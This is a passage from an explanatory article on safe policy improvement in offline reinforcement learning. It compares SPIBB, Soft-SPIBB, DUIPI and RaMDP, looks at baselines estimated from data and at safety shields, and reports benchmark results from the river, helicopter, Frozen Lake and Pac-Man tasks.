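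DUIPI did best on large datasets and hardly improved on smaller ones. With up to 50,000 steps of data, it repeated the baseline's preferred action in each state. Its 1%-CVaR rose from 30.1 with 100,000 steps to 37.7 with 500,000. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent delayed the improvement. At that setting, DUIPI still returned the baseline's preferred actions below 500,000 steps and reached a 1%-CVaR of 35.4 at 500,000. With a million steps, the stricter setting made no difference.

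### What bounds that never fail reveal

The stated confidence allowed the guarantees in this test to fail in up to 1 per cent of runs, or 100 out of 10,000, but none failed. The true failure rate is probably below 0.03 per cent, so the bounds are looser than the stated confidence requires.

The soft method's guaranteed level is far below its measured scores. The guaranteed level is 21.5, only 0.8 above the score of a uniformly random policy, while even the method's worst 100 runs averaged more than 29. The proof assumes that every error reaches its limit and hurts the new policy on every visit, and it doesn't count the improvement predicted from the data. Small datasets barely test the guarantee, because the new policy copies the baseline almost exactly and so can't score eight points below it.

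DUIPI's guaranteed level came within 0.4 points of its 1%-CVaR after a million steps, but it isn't a proven bound because it depends on a linear approximation, uncorrelated errors and normally distributed action values. Ten thousand runs on a single river benchmark show only that these assumptions worked there with a great deal of data. When tuned, DUIPI was less cautious and performed poorly on the same benchmark, which is a reason not to rely on its confidence level elsewhere.

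The soft method's bound has a condition too: it requires independent returns, but the river data come from one continuous run.

### Data from another policy

Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on their grid with data collected by a uniformly random policy, while SPIBB still copied the original baseline. This breaks the safety proof's assumption that the baseline collected the data. Both SPIBB versions still clearly outperformed the other methods, but they were no longer completely safe when N∧ was 10 or less and the dataset held 20 trajectories or fewer.

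The change also removed RaMDP's advantage over the naive learner. A random policy tries all the actions in a state about equally often, so a penalty based on counts barely distinguishes them. Thomas and colleagues' test, which reweights the trajectories, became less able to find improvements because a policy that heads for the goal behaves very differently from a random one.

### A baseline estimated from the data

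SPIBB needs a substitute for the baseline's action probabilities when they are unknown. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, use the observed frequencies N(s,a)/N(s), where N(s,a) is the number of times action a was taken in state s and N(s) is the number of visits to s. In states with no data, they give all actions equal probability. SPIBB then copies these estimated probabilities.

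In the three-action example, the estimated baseline chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.900, 0.092 and 0.008. Πb-SPIBB with N∧ = 10 moves A's probability to B and earns 0.6488, compared with 0.6485 when it uses the true probabilities. The error in the estimated baseline is tiny here because all 500 records come from one state. In a process with many states, some have only a few records, and the estimated baseline can be very inaccurate in those states.

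Simão and colleagues add a term to the permitted loss to cover this error:

(2R_max/(1−γ)) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of trajectories, and the failure probability rises by 2δ′. The bound counts trajectories instead of single records because each step in a trajectory depends on the steps before it. No setting of the algorithm can remove the term. If one could, the algorithm would have to return an optimal policy from an empty dataset whenever the dataset's owner declared that an optimal policy had produced it.

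For 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, rewards up to 1 and δ′ = 0.025, the extra loss is 15.7 with 2,000 trajectories, although no policy in this problem can be worth more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 49 million trajectories. The proof also applies the original guarantee as if the estimated baseline had collected the data, although the learner calculated that baseline from the data afterwards.

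The measured losses were much smaller. Simão and colleagues ran 250,000 random problems with η = 0.9 and compared methods by their 1 per cent quantile. On very small datasets, the quantile for SPIBB with the estimated baseline was close to that of the estimated baseline itself, which was well below the true baseline's. From around 100 trajectories, it matched the quantile for SPIBB with the true baseline. RaMDP and the naive learner had fairly high averages but often returned policies much worse than the estimated baseline.

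On average, both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB did slightly better with the estimated baseline than with the true one. Simão and colleagues argue that chance sometimes makes the estimate favour good actions, and that where it favours bad ones, the learner can avoid the state. The estimate may also help because it gives zero probability to any action that was never recorded in a visited state. A good baseline rarely takes bad actions, so the unrecorded ones are more likely to be bad, and SPIBB with the true baseline would have to keep taking them.

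Their second test used the simulated helicopter, with 1,000 datasets of each size and the pseudo-counts from Laroche and colleagues' neural method. They estimated the baseline with either a neural classifier or the pseudo-counts. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average, and "better" in the table is the share of learned policies that scored higher.

| Method | Baseline used | Better, 3,000 records | 1% quantile, 3,000 | Better, 10,000 records | 1% quantile, 10,000 |
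|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | true | 93% | 1.90 | 99% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB | neural estimate | 58% | 1.43 | 97% | 2.15 |
| SPIBB | pseudo-count estimate | 51% | 1.21 | 93% | 1.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB | true | 99% | 2.31 | 100% | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB | neural estimate | 76% | 1.71 | 99.6% | 2.47 |
| Soft-SPIBB | pseudo-count estimate | 79% | 1.51 | 98% | 2.09 |
| RaMDP | none | 0.6% | −0.99 | 88% | 0.23 |
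| Double-DQN | none | 0.1% | −1.00 | 8% | −1.00 |

Double-DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network, has no protection against uncertainty. With 10,000 records, estimating the baseline reduced Soft-SPIBB's performance only slightly. With 3,000 records, about a quarter of Soft-SPIBB's policies and nearly half of SPIBB's were worse than the true baseline. Most of the losses were modest, and with the neural estimate, 90 per cent of Soft-SPIBB's policies scored above 2.12. The loss therefore exceeded 0.15 in just under one dataset in ten. An owner unwilling to accept any loss should have kept the old controller.

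The copies were poor policies. With 10,000 records, the neural copy averaged 1.88 and the pseudo-count copy 1.26. Soft-SPIBB still averaged 3.45 with the pseudo-count copy, almost as much as the 3.54 it reached with the true baseline. Soft-SPIBB's budget lets the learner correct the copy a little at every state-action pair, whereas SPIBB has to reproduce the copy's mistakes wherever records are few.

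In the 2019 helicopter test, RaMDP stayed below the baseline at every strength up to κ = 0.1. It later averaged 3.16 with κ = 1 and 10,000 records, more than SPIBB with either estimated baseline. Its 1 per cent quantile was 0.23, still far below SPIBB's in both cases, so some of its policies were again very bad despite the high average.

### Removing dangerous actions with a shield

Galesloot and colleagues compute their shield, which is meant to keep a policy out of unsafe states, from Hoeffding intervals for the transition probabilities and a list of unsafe and target states. For every action, they calculate the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities in the intervals and the safest behaviour afterwards:

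safe(s,a) = min over admissible P of Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) safe(s′)

safe(s) = maxₐ safe(s,a)

The value is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. The shield allows an action only if safe(s,a) > 1−θ, where θ is the tolerated risk. Suppose that θ = 0.2 and that an action on an icy grid of 64 states led into a hole in 5 of 100 records. With the permitted failure probability of 0.1 split over some 770 possible transitions, the interval's margin is 0.22. The worst-case risk is then 0.27, so the shield removes the action. With 20 falls in 400 records the observed rate is the same, but the worst-case risk drops to 0.16 and the action stays, provided its other outcomes are safe. (Galesloot and colleagues also add a few invented records to each estimate, which this example leaves out.)

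The shield changes the baseline by dividing each removed action's probability equally among the allowed actions. SPIBB then copies this shielded baseline at pairs with few records and optimises only over allowed actions. DUIPI can also use the shield, by giving removed actions a value of minus infinity. SPIBB's improvement guarantee is now relative to the shielded baseline, so if the shield removes a high-return action that carries a small risk, the new policy can meet the guarantee and still have a lower return than the original baseline.

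The safety guarantee covers one action at a time, because it assumes the safest behaviour afterwards. Suppose that at each of ten steps the agent can choose a safe action or a faster one with a 15 per cent risk of falling. The faster action passes the test at every step, since its risk is below 20 per cent and the agent could choose only safe actions afterwards. A policy that always takes the faster action has an 80 per cent chance of falling. Galesloot and colleagues say that they ignore past risk, which keeps the calculation manageable.

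A 2026 study tested shielded and ordinary versions of SPIBB and DUIPI, with 1,000 runs per setting and baselines estimated from the data. The 1%-CVaR for each setting is therefore the average of only the ten worst runs.

| Benchmark | States | Danger | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 50 | five traps | average slightly below zero at first, but better than without the shield |
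| Wet Chicken | 26 | waterfall, with a large penalty | average above zero at all dataset sizes |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | holes in the ice | almost no policies with a negative score |
| Pac-Man | 117,649 | two moving ghosts | worst runs better than the average without the shield, at all dataset sizes |

The shield helped most on small datasets, and it generally raised the worst runs more than the average. With enough data, the unshielded versions caught up. On Frozen Lake with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal, so they scored just above zero. The unshielded versions also missed the goal, and they took unsafe actions.

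These scores measure safety only indirectly. Unsafe states carry negative rewards in all four benchmarks and safe ones never do, so a policy with a negative score must sometimes enter an unsafe state. A policy with a positive score may enter them too, because rewards at the goal can offset occasional falls.

The shielded versions were also given the unsafe states, the targets and the list of possible transitions, which the ordinary versions lacked. This prior knowledge probably explains much of the gain on small datasets. In the Frozen Lake example, an action that can lead into a hole needs more than 120 records to pass at θ = 0.2, even if none of them ended in a fall. If no action passes, the shield keeps the action with the lowest worst-case risk and any others whose risk is close to it. With few records, that choice depends mainly on which actions can lead to a hole, and this information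 comes from the list of transitions, not from the counts. An engineer may well have such a list for a machine, but nobody has one for a patient's response to a treatment.

More data can make the shield less protective, because the intervals narrow and more actions pass the fixed limit θ. On some benchmarks, the shielded baseline's performance declined as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues found it difficult to choose one θ that works for both small and large datasets, so they chose a value to suit small ones and used it for all sizes.
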